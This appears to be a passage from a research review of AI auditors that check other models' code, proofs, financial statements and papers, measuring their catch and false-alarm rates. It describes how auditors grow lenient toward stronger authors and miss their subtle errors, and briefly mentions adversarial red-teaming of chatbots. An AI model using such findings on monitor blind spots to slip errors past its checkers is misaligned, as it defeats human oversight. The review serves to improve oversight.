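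Studies of real pull requests test auditors on naturally occurring bugs but don't report false-alarm rates. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 1,000 open-source changes that had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best auditor, running Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, was 47.7%. Auditors did much worse on code from one large company's private repositories, where they more often needed to know about the rest of the project.

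Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *CR-Bench-v2*, using 174 pull requests and mostly older models. The best systems found only about a third of the known bugs. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but "useful" included style suggestions, so that figure is not flag precision either. Every pull request in both benchmarks contained a known bug, so there were no clean ones for measuring false alarms.

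| Work audited | Source | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short programs | Dong | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short programs, with the extra sentence | Dong | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| Scientific code, single step named | Dong | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Tables of data, model alone | Dong | 46.4% | 2.9% |
| Solutions to science problems | Ren and colleagues | 61% | 17% |
| Astrophysics papers, best system | Zubeldia and colleagues | 70.6% | not reported |
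| Open-source pull requests, best system | Yang and colleagues | 71.9% | not measured |

A high catch rate is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Farrag describes a test by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve models checked hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they flagged from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

### When the clean items are not clean

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires work that really is correct, and researchers often treat flawed work as correct. In Dong's results study, eight of the auditor's 12 "false alarms" were right. Seven of those eight packages had a report saying that the program read its inputs from a particular file, when they were written into the code. Two had the wrong unit label (one package had both defects). The four flags that really were false rested on wrong calculations or, in one case, a nonexistent syntax error.

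The auditor missed the same two defects in as many as four other "clean" packages, which the original scoring counts as correct acceptances. Reading only the flagged items can lower the measured false-alarm rate but cannot reveal such misses, so a fair check should also include a sample of the items the auditor accepted.

Other studies have run into the same problem. Farrag checked the labels of the supposedly correct programs against the strongest public tests available, but 79 of those that passed turned out to have defects. Experts working with Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the science problems they sampled were defective, with a wrong reference answer or conditions that no answer could satisfy. Two of these problems caused false alarms, because the author's attempts to deal with an impossible problem looked suspicious.

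Wrong labels on 3% of the "correct" items can more than double a good auditor's measured false-alarm rate. Suppose those items are actually faulty and the auditor catches 80% of them. These catches would be counted as false alarms, so an auditor with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 4.3%. The effect is relatively smaller for a worse auditor, whose true rate of 30% would appear as 31.5%.

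But one can't assume that most false alarms are actually correct. Dong had the auditor read the 150 correct short programs again, and it flagged 20. When a flag gave a specific input, Dong ran both the program and the benchmark's reference solution on it. The outputs differed for two of the flagged programs and matched on every input for nine. The flags on the other nine gave no usable input, so they remain unresolved.

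Items labelled faulty can be mislabelled too. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 40 tasks and found that three did not contain a concrete bug that a reviewer could have detected. Some SciCode tests reject correct solutions, so a few of the 81 scientific programs labelled faulty in Dong's study may be correct.

False-alarm rates are hard to measure on published articles because the articles may contain real errors. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether journal articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every one. If the articles were all correct, its false-alarm rate would be close to 100%. A spot check found that some of the reported errors were not errors, but others were real and minor, such as "increasing" where the article should have had "decreasing".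 Whether to count the minor ones as false alarms depends on what the auditor is for.

### How much can a small sample tell?

If an auditor misses 9 of 52 faulty items, its measured miss rate is 17%, but another 52 items from the same source could easily give 12% or 25%. A 95% interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, and here it runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

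The *Wilson interval* is a good choice for small samples. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of items and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

It also gives a sensible result when the count is zero. Dong's coded check flagged none of the 74 clean packages, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. If an auditor raises no false alarms on 15 clean papers, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

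Measuring a miss rate of about 17% to within 5 percentage points takes around 220 faulty items. If 10% of the author's work is faulty, someone has to check whether each of about 2,200 items is correct to find that many. This is one reason researchers plant faults instead.

The Wilson formula also assumes that the items are independent, and they often are not. Dong's 110 faulty programs came from only 56 problems, because Claude Haiku often failed the same problem twice. Treating the programs as independent gives an interval of 22% to 39% for the 30.0% catch rate. Dong resampled whole problems instead and got a wider interval of 20.0% to 40.7%.

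That method works poorly at low rates. In Dong's simulations, when the true rate was 3%, the 95% interval contained it only about 80% of the time. Low false-alarm rates are therefore less certain than their published intervals suggest, and these are the rates that matter most when faults are rare.

All these intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or for differences between the test set and the work the auditor will check once deployed.

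### Planted faults and natural ones

Evidence suggests that planted faults can be much easier to catch than natural ones. Dong planted faults in 92 short programs, and the same auditor that caught 30% of the natural faults caught 90 of the 92 planted ones (98%). It also flagged 11 of the 92 unaltered versions. The planted and natural faults were in different problems, which may explain part of the gap in catch rates, but the gap is very large.

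*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program for checking scientific manuscripts that found 67 of 68 planted errors with no false alarms. But when a model judged 379 of the program's findings on 27 real papers, it rated 14% as true and 60% as false. The planted errors were fake citation commands and broken cross-references, which simple text checks find almost perfectly. Most of the findings on the real papers came from attempts to look up references in databases, a different part of the program that the planted errors hadn't tested.

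Natural errors are not always hard to catch. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Google's system on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science. The system found 26 of their 29 known errors (89.7%), although with so few errors the 95% interval runs from 74% to 96%. People had already noticed these errors and considered them serious enough for a retraction, so errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to catch. The reported results give no false-alarm rate.

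A test may plant realistic errors in unrealistic proportions. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in equal numbers, and three of the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. If most errors in real papers are subtle, the overall catch rates overstate how well these systems would do on real papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors and did not measure false alarms, notes that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

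The solution is to report a separate catch rate for each type of fault, then weight those rates by how often each type occurs in the work to be audited. In Dong's data study, the seven faults were equally common, and the model caught 46.4% overall. It caught none of the 20 cases of duplicated rows, and that is the relevant rate for a laboratory where duplicated rows are the usual problem.

### Working back from flags to the error rate

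If the catch rate and false-alarm rate are known, the share of work that an auditor flags is enough to estimate how much of the work is really faulty. The flag rate is the sum of true flags and false flags:

flag rate = ec + (1 − e)f

Solving for e gives:

error rate = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)

Suppose an auditor with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 14% of an author's work. The author's estimated error rate is (14 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 8%. In 1,000 pieces of work, 80 would then be faulty. The auditor would flag 48 of those and 92 of the 920 correct ones, 140 in all. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

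The estimate depends on the accuracy of both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and it is especially sensitive to the false-alarm rate when faults are rare. This table shows the estimated error rate for the same 14% flag rate under different assumptions.

| | False-alarm rate 7% | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 13% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate 40% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| Catch rate 60% | 13% | 8% | 2% |
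| Catch rate 80% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

The formula also magnifies chance variation in the flag rate, because it divides by c − f. If the 14% comes from 1,000 pieces of work, its 95% interval is about 2 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.5 doubles that, so the interval for the error rate would run from about 4% to 12% even if c and f were known exactly. For Dong's auditor of short programs, c − f is only 14 points, so an error of one point in the flag rate moves the estimate by about seven points. When c and f are equal, the flag rate doesn't depend on the error rate, so the formula can't estimate it.

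Using a catch rate measured on planted faults can make the estimated error rate far too low. At its measured rates on natural faults, Dong's auditor would flag 17.5% of the short programs, and the formula correctly gives an error rate of 11%. With the 98% catch rate from the planted faults, the formula gives about 2%.

The formula also fails when the rates were measured on a different kind of work. The panel used by Ren and colleagues flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems. Its measured false-alarm rate was 17%, so the formula gives an impossible error rate of about −33%. The 17% came from a sample of hard problems in which the researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier auditor had flagged. The panel's false-alarm rate on the easy problems must have been far lower. A smaller mismatch would produce a wrong but plausible error rate, which would be harder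 to notice than a negative one.

Another approach avoids using c and f altogether. Experts check a random sample of the flagged work and a random sample of the accepted work, and the error rate is then:

error rate = (faulty share of flagged work × flag rate) + (faulty share of accepted work × (1 − flag rate))

In the example above, 34% of the flagged work and 3.7% of the accepted work is faulty, which again gives 8% overall. Ren and colleagues applied this method to the results of their earlier, single auditor. For the three strongest author models, it raised the estimated share of shortcuts from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry.

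This takes more time because experts have to read work that the auditor accepted, most of which will be fine. The two shares also depend on how often the author model makes mistakes, so they need to be measured again whenever that model changes.

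## Do false alarms fall as the auditor becomes more capable?

An auditor often checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. If it gets the problem wrong, it may reject a correct answer because the two don't match.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and returning either of the two in the colour Alice moved makes the bags match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, the small model being audited, got this right. The auditor, GPT-4o, first counted two balls that would work, but then counted only one, gave the probability as 1/5 (one ball in six would be 1/6) and rejected the answer.

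False alarms of this kind should become rarer as auditors get better at solving problems. But auditors also raise false alarms because they misunderstand what the work is supposed to contain, or because they flag work on slight suspicion. More capable models are not reliably better at avoiding either mistake.

### Harder problems lead to more false alarms

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both author and auditor. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate. The auditors then judged eight sampled answers from each author to each problem, without seeing the official solution.

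When the researchers sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, the false-alarm rate rose steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. This happened in all three subjects and across model families. The catch rate showed no clear trend.

A simple model explains why the two rates behave so differently. Suppose an auditor solves a problem correctly with probability s, and flags any answer that differs from its own. It flags a correct answer whenever its own is wrong. It misses a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the author. If q is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, then:

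false-alarm rate = 1 − s

catch rate = 1 − (1 − s)q

Mathematics problems usually have many possible wrong answers, so q is small and the catch rate stays high even when s is low. An auditor that can't solve the problem still rejects most wrong answers, but only because they differ from its own wrong answer.

Two wrong answers are more likely to coincide, so q is larger, when a question has only a few possible answers. With three options, two wrong answers coincide half the time if both wrong options are equally popular. An auditor that always picks a wrong option would then flag every correct answer and only half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50%, worse than guessing, on hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, some of which had three options.

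The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's audits of 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty to see how often false alarms came with solving mistakes. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, and the share was lower on easier problems. This supports the explanation that solving mistakes lead to false alarms, but about 61% of the false alarms on hard problems had no identified solving mistake. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small model and may have missed some mistakes or invented others.

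The link between problem difficulty and false alarms also appeared with a much larger auditor, Qwen3-235B, and under two other prompts, one of which told the auditor to solve the problem first. It appeared again with the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which reason at length before giving a verdict. Their catch rate also improved as problems got easier, so longer reasoning seems to help auditors find errors in work that is within their ability.

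### How much does the auditor's ability help?

Across all problems, the models that solved more of them were also better auditors, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Lu and colleagues likewise found that an auditor's accuracy tends to rise with its own solving ability, although their other measures gave a more mixed picture. The pattern in Zhou and colleagues' data depends on how hard the problems are:

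- On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost in proportion to solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, extra ability made little difference. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and was flat in the other two subjects.
- On the easiest problems, many models could solve nearly everything, so solving ability no longer predicted which of them would audit well.

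Zhou and colleagues interpret the result on hard problems to mean that an auditor must reach a threshold of ability before further improvement helps. But the best models solved only about 60% of these problems, and the researchers say none was good enough to benefit. The threshold is therefore a guess about stronger models, since the study included no auditor above it.

The result on easy problems is also less discouraging than it sounds. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points. Finding a subtle error in someone else's argument takes more than the ability to solve the problem, and the models' solving scores were too close to 100% to reflect that difference.

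In the simple model above, an auditor that only compares answers has a balanced accuracy of (1 + s)/2 if wrong answers never coincide. The table compares this with approximate results that Zhou and colleagues report for mathematics.

| Problems | Auditor | Share it solves | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy from comparing answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
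| Hard | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Medium | a weaker model | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Medium | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% | 90% |

Qwen3-32B falls 10 to 15 points short of what it could achieve by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. This calculation is rough because models often make the same mistakes. Still, it suggests that a capable auditor does not make full use of its ability, perhaps because a plausible argument from the audited model persuades it to accept a wrong answer.

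Balanced accuracy combines the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so these results do not show how much of any improvement came from fewer false alarms. One comparison reports the rates separately. On reasoning problems in ordinary language from the strongest author, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but it also caught fewer errors, which suggests that it was more lenient.

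These models are old, and many problems that were hard for them will be easy for current ones, but false alarms have not gone away. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, write programs to check whether an AI agent had done its task properly. Across models, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid work but failed to accept 29.8% to 78.9% of the valid work. For some models, the programs sometimes reached no decision on valid work, but at least 57% of each model's failures to accept it were explicit rejections.

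The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of task. On average, the programs failed to accept about 21% of valid work on tasks that involved calling software tools, 60% on coding tasks and 72% on what *VerifierBench* calls "state" tasks. On the state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs let through none of the benchmark's attacks but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

### Correct arithmetic and wrong assumptions

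In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the auditor makes a different kind of mistake. The premises of a puzzle are that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, along with some facts about other mammals, and the question is whether one can infer that platypuses are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the puzzle rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. The auditor, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected this answer and gave "no" as the correct one.

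The researchers count this as a failure to solve the problem. The auditor's claim about platypuses was correct, but it relied on outside knowledge, which the problem did not allow.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) found this kind of mistake on a much larger scale. It tested whether models could tell if a company's financial statements were consistent. Panda took the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies and simplified them to about 37 current-year figures per company. The main comparison used the 43 unaltered sets and 62 sets in which Panda had changed one visible figure. Fourteen models checked these sets against the same list of accounting relationships.

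| Auditor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

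Twelve of the fourteen auditors caught at least 87% of the errors, but nine of those twelve also flagged at least 95% of the correct statements. The seven in the last row flagged every statement, so their verdicts gave no information about which statements were wrong.

Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 rested on correct calculations, so better arithmetic would not have prevented those. For Cisco, the model added up cash, money owed by customers and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that the statement gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items that the simplified statement left out, such as prepaid expenses. GPT-4.1 accepted only two of the correct sets of statements, from UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, and in both the visible figures happened to roughly add up.

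An ordinary program made the same mistake when given the same kind of rules. With 15 relationships that hold exactly in the unaltered data, Panda's program raised no false alarms and caught 51.6% of the errors in this sample. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, including some that are unreliable when items are omitted, its catch rate and false-alarm rate both rose to 100%.

The prompt's checklist encouraged the mistake by having the auditor check whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory equalled total current assets, and in Cisco's simplified statement they do not. Panda wrote another version that warns the auditor not to assume that the visible items make up the total, but reports no results for it. The only test of other wordings used MiniMax M2.5, which still flagged everything under a short prompt without the checklist and under one with worked examples. The checklist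 was therefore not the only cause for that model, and how much it mattered for the others is unknown.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score needs qualifying too. The test included only 43 correct sets of statements, so the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. Some of the planted errors were also easy to spot because they left odd decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, Sonnet 4's catch rate fell to 79.0%, but it still raised no false alarms, so it did have real skill at this task.

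The newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not show that skill. They flagged every correct set of statements, for much the same reasons as GPT-4.1. Panda ran them with the default settings of Anthropic's command-line tool, and different settings might have given a different result. Even so, a company that upgraded from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 with this prompt would have gone from no false alarms to a false alarm on every correct set.

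Sonnet 4.6 raises far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.1 when checking references to recent papers. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can detect invented citations, and some of the real papers it includes are too recent to be in a model's training data. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the real references in a set from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% in a set from 2024 and 2025. Models whose training data ended earlier tended to flag any reference they did not recognise. On the newer set, Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 12.0% of real references and Opus 4.7 only 7.3%, close to their rates on the older set.

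More recent knowledge seems to have prevented the false alarms here, but the benefit will fade as new papers appear. Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate was 12% on citations and 100% on financial statements, so the rate on one task can be a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Strictness can hide a difference in skill

A more capable auditor may also flag more or less readily than the one it replaces. Dong compared CrossAudit's usual auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same short Python programs. Dong calls Sonnet 4.6 the stronger model, but may only mean that it is stronger than Claude Haiku, the author model from the same company.

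Whether false alarms fall as the auditor becomes more capable depends entirely on which findings count as flags. The table gives the catch and false-alarm rates after eight readings, with d′ and the criterion calculated from them. A higher d′ means the auditor is more skilled, and a higher criterion means it flags less readily.

| What counts as a flag | Auditor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
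| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockers only | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Blockers only | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.04 | 1.81 |
| Any finding | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Any finding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Sonnet 4.6 raises about a fifth as many false alarms as Terra if only blockers count, but it also catches almost nothing. If any finding counts, it raises nearly twice as many false alarms and catches far more. It reported findings on many of the programs but seldom graded them as serious enough to block the work. Its d′ of 0.04 is weak evidence of the model's skill because it comes from only nine flags, four on faulty programs and five on correct ones.

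Another weakness of the comparison is that CrossAudit ran Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated readings nearly identical, while Terra's readings varied. Eight readings therefore gave Terra many more chances than Sonnet to flag something new. The gap in catch rate was 26.4 points with eight readings but 10.1 with one.

GPT-6 Astra and Terra come from the same company, so comparing them is a better test. With four readings each, and counting only blockers, Astra caught 32.7% of the faulty programs and Terra about 21%. Their false-alarm rates were nearly equal, at 10.7% and 11.0%. That makes Astra's d′ about 0.8 and Terra's about 0.4. The 95% interval for the gap in catch rate is wide, from 2.9 to 21.3 points, and Dong had not planned this comparison in advance.

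So Astra was probably the more skilled auditor, but its extra skill led to more catches and no drop in false alarms. By the bell-curve formulas, raising Astra's threshold until it caught only 21% of the faulty programs would cut its false-alarm rate to about 6%. Whoever runs the auditor has to adjust the threshold to choose how to divide the gain between more catches and fewer false alarms.

Which of two auditors raises more false alarms can also depend on the task. Claude Haiku raised far more than Terra on the tables of data described earlier. But on scientific code with the single step named, Haiku flagged only 18.0% of the correct programs, half of Terra's rate. This lower rate does not indicate greater skill, since Haiku's catch rate was also 46.9 points lower.

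*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that safe models got worse marks when the auditor was stronger. The system it describes scores the safety of chatbots for use in Norway. The "auditor" is a model that plays a user and tries to draw out unsafe answers, and a second model, the judge, marks the conversation. The worse marks may not mean more false alarms, because the judge does the checking, not the auditor.

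More capable questioners lowered the scores of safe chatbots. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the scores were too close together to tell the chatbots apart. In one comparison, a larger questioner also made it harder to distinguish an ordinary chatbot from a version that researchers had altered to stop it refusing requests. The chance that the ordinary version got the higher score fell from 97% to 89%. Harder questions may have exposed real failures, so these results don't necessarily mean that false alarms increased.

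The results for the judge bear more directly on this question. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild mark or a pass to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had marked as serious. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it marked them again. The 122-billion-parameter judge was also stricter than the 35-billion one, but there were no independent labels to show whether the stricter marks were right.

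### What would a better model fix?

A more capable auditor can make fewer errors in solving the task, make different assumptions about it, or have a different threshold for flagging a problem. There is good evidence that solving errors become rarer, but the assumptions and the threshold can change for better or worse.

Suppose an auditor flags 20% of correct answers, and 39% of those false alarms contain a solving mistake, as with GPT-4o on hard problems. If a better model eliminated the false alarms that contain such mistakes and nothing else changed, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 12%. Reducing it further would require changing the auditor's assumptions or its threshold for flagging an answer.

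Reading a sample of the current auditor's false alarms is a quick way to find out what is causing them. If the auditor is making calculation errors or misreading files, a stronger model will probably help. If its calculations are right but it expects something the work was never meant to contain, the first thing to try is a clearer description of the task. In Dong's study of scientific code, this nearly halved the false alarms but also reduced catches. If the complaints are true but trivial, the remedy is a higher threshold for what counts as a flag.

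## Can a weaker model audit a stronger one?

A weaker model can audit a stronger one on tasks where checking the work takes less ability than producing it. On many other tasks, the auditor's catch rate falls steeply as the audited model gets better, until the auditor accepts nearly everything.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Factoring a number is the standard example of work that is hard to do but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Zhou and colleagues give this example, along with optimisation problems in which the solver can supply a "dual certificate", a second set of numbers that proves no better solution exists. In both cases, the auditor doesn't need to know how the author found the answer.

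Showing that work is faulty can also be easy, because one counterexample is enough. If a sorting program puts one short list in the wrong order, it has a bug. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct code change often requires a broad search, while proving a change wrong usually takes only a few well-aimed guesses and checks.

Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the work is correct. An auditor that flags a program only after seeing it fail will raise few false alarms, but its catch rate depends on whether it tries an input that makes the program fail.

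*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. This was true of multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit grading criteria helped.

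This failure is surprising, at least for problems with a single right answer. If an auditor solves the problem itself and only checks whether the author's answer matches, its verdict is right at least as often as its own answer. An auditor whose verdicts are right less often than its answers must be judging in some other way.

How hard a task is to check depends mostly on whether the auditor can confirm the result without repeating the work.

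| Task | How an auditor can check it | Is checking easier? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factoring a number | Multiply the factors | Yes, much easier |
| Solving a Sudoku | Check each row, column and box | Yes, much easier |
| Showing that a program has a bug | Run it on an input where it fails | Yes, once someone has found the input |
| Showing that a program has no bugs | Rule out every possible failure | Often not |
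| Solving a multi-step mathematics problem | Follow every step, or solve it again | Often not |
| Choosing a research project | Predict how the research will turn out | No |

### Stronger authors make less visible errors

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is better at mathematics than Qwen2.5-72B despite having fewer parameters, so the 17% is the catch rate for a weaker model auditing a stronger one.

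Catch rates fell in all three subjects and for nearly every auditor as authors improved, so the problem is not limited to auditors weaker than the author. They also fell for auditors that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and under two other prompts.

Strong authors' wrong answers tend to be on harder problems, which could have explained the result. To rule this out, the researchers used only problems that every author had got wrong at least once, and compared one wrong answer from each author on each problem.

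False alarms also became rarer as the authors improved. Most auditors accepted more than 70% of correct answers from any author, and close to 100% of those from the strongest. This greater leniency towards strong authors is unlikely to explain such a large drop in catches on its own. For example, if Qwen2.5-72B flagged 10% of Llama's correct answers, the bell-curve formulas imply that it would have to flag only about 0.3% of Qwen3-32B's correct answers for its skill to be the same on both authors.

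Zhou and colleagues think the cause is the kind of mistake each author makes. A strong author may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong solution, while a weak author is more likely to contradict itself.

In one example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that the sum is odd if one person picks 2 and the other picks an odd prime. It then counted this case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The right answer is 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. An auditor could do this just by noticing the contradiction.

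To test the explanation more widely, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for visible errors: contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Wrong answers from stronger models contained fewer of these errors. This fits the explanation, but comparing catch rates on visible and hidden errors from the same model would test it more directly.

Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the drop. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, nearly every author will be marked wrong on it, so the comparison is likely to include that problem. A strong author's answer may be correct, and an auditor that rightly accepts it is recorded as missing an error. The researchers had other programs and two models recheck answers that the first program marked wrong. This would identify correct answers in an unusual format, but not mistakes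 in the answer key.

Fewer errors can get through even when the catch rate is lower. Suppose a weak author gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong and a strong author gets 100 wrong. If the auditor catches 68% of the weak author's errors and 17% of the strong author's, it misses 128 and 83 respectively. The strong author's work is still more reliable after the audit, but the auditor caught only 17 errors in it, compared with 272 in the weak author's.

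### When does a stronger auditor help?

A stronger auditor might help if strong authors are hard to audit. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as auditors. They discarded the answers that the auditor flagged and measured the verifier gain, which is how much more accurate the remaining answers were than the author's full set.

In mathematics, GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as an auditor on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones, or when the model being audited was strong. The cheaper Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-4o in these cases mainly because neither helped much, raising accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. On problems that were hard but not among the hardest, GPT-4o was clearly the better auditor and led to substantially more accurate answers.

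The researchers suggest first measuring both auditors' balanced accuracy on a sample of problems, and paying for the larger one only if it scores much higher.

The strong model can instead audit a weaker author. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B without an audit, and 2.5 points less accurate when GPT-4o audited both. Those problems were unusually favourable, and across all the problems in each subject, auditing closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of author models.

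On the same 181 problems, the small model Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% of the time when GPT-4o audited it. GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time on its own. It used an average of 193 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to audit an answer, compared with 482 to write one, but Qwen3-4B also used 551 tokens on each answer.

### Auditing on a small budget

An auditor can also be at a disadvantage because it has less time than the author had. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported an OpenAI experiment on how much reasoning an auditor needs. They collected bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex audit the same code with different limits on how much it could reason.

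The auditor found a large share of the serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens that the author had used. A larger token budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the auditor's confidence more accurate. As the budget shrank, though, the catch rate fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

That difference is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that capable models make errors that are harder to spot. But OpenAI's author and auditor were the same underlying model, so the auditor may also have shared the author's blind spots.

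The test counted only known bugs. The list came from an earlier AI reviewer, so it probably left out many of the bugs that AI reviewers find hardest. The share that GPT-5.1-Codex found may therefore be well above its catch rate on all the serious bugs in the code.

In June 2024, OpenAI introduced an earlier auditor, CriticGPT, which was trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Trębacz and colleagues say CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for everyday use.

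Many later auditors saw only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the OpenAI team let it read the whole repository and run the code. Running the code can settle questions the auditor would otherwise have to reason through, so this access may matter even more for an auditor that reasons less well than the model that wrote the code.

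### Can the auditor say what is wrong?

An auditor can flag faulty work without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects, in which experts had marked the errors. Some errors were a model's own mistakes, and models or people had introduced the others deliberately.

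Each auditor had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify the error. A Claude model judged whether the auditor's description of the error matched the expert's. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

The table shows how often the best model identified the error in flawed work. This is a stricter measure than the catch rate.

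| Work audited | Best model | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Solutions to graduate-level science questions | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, shown a correct solution) |
| Solutions to problems that apply theorems | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, shown a correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
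| Arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |

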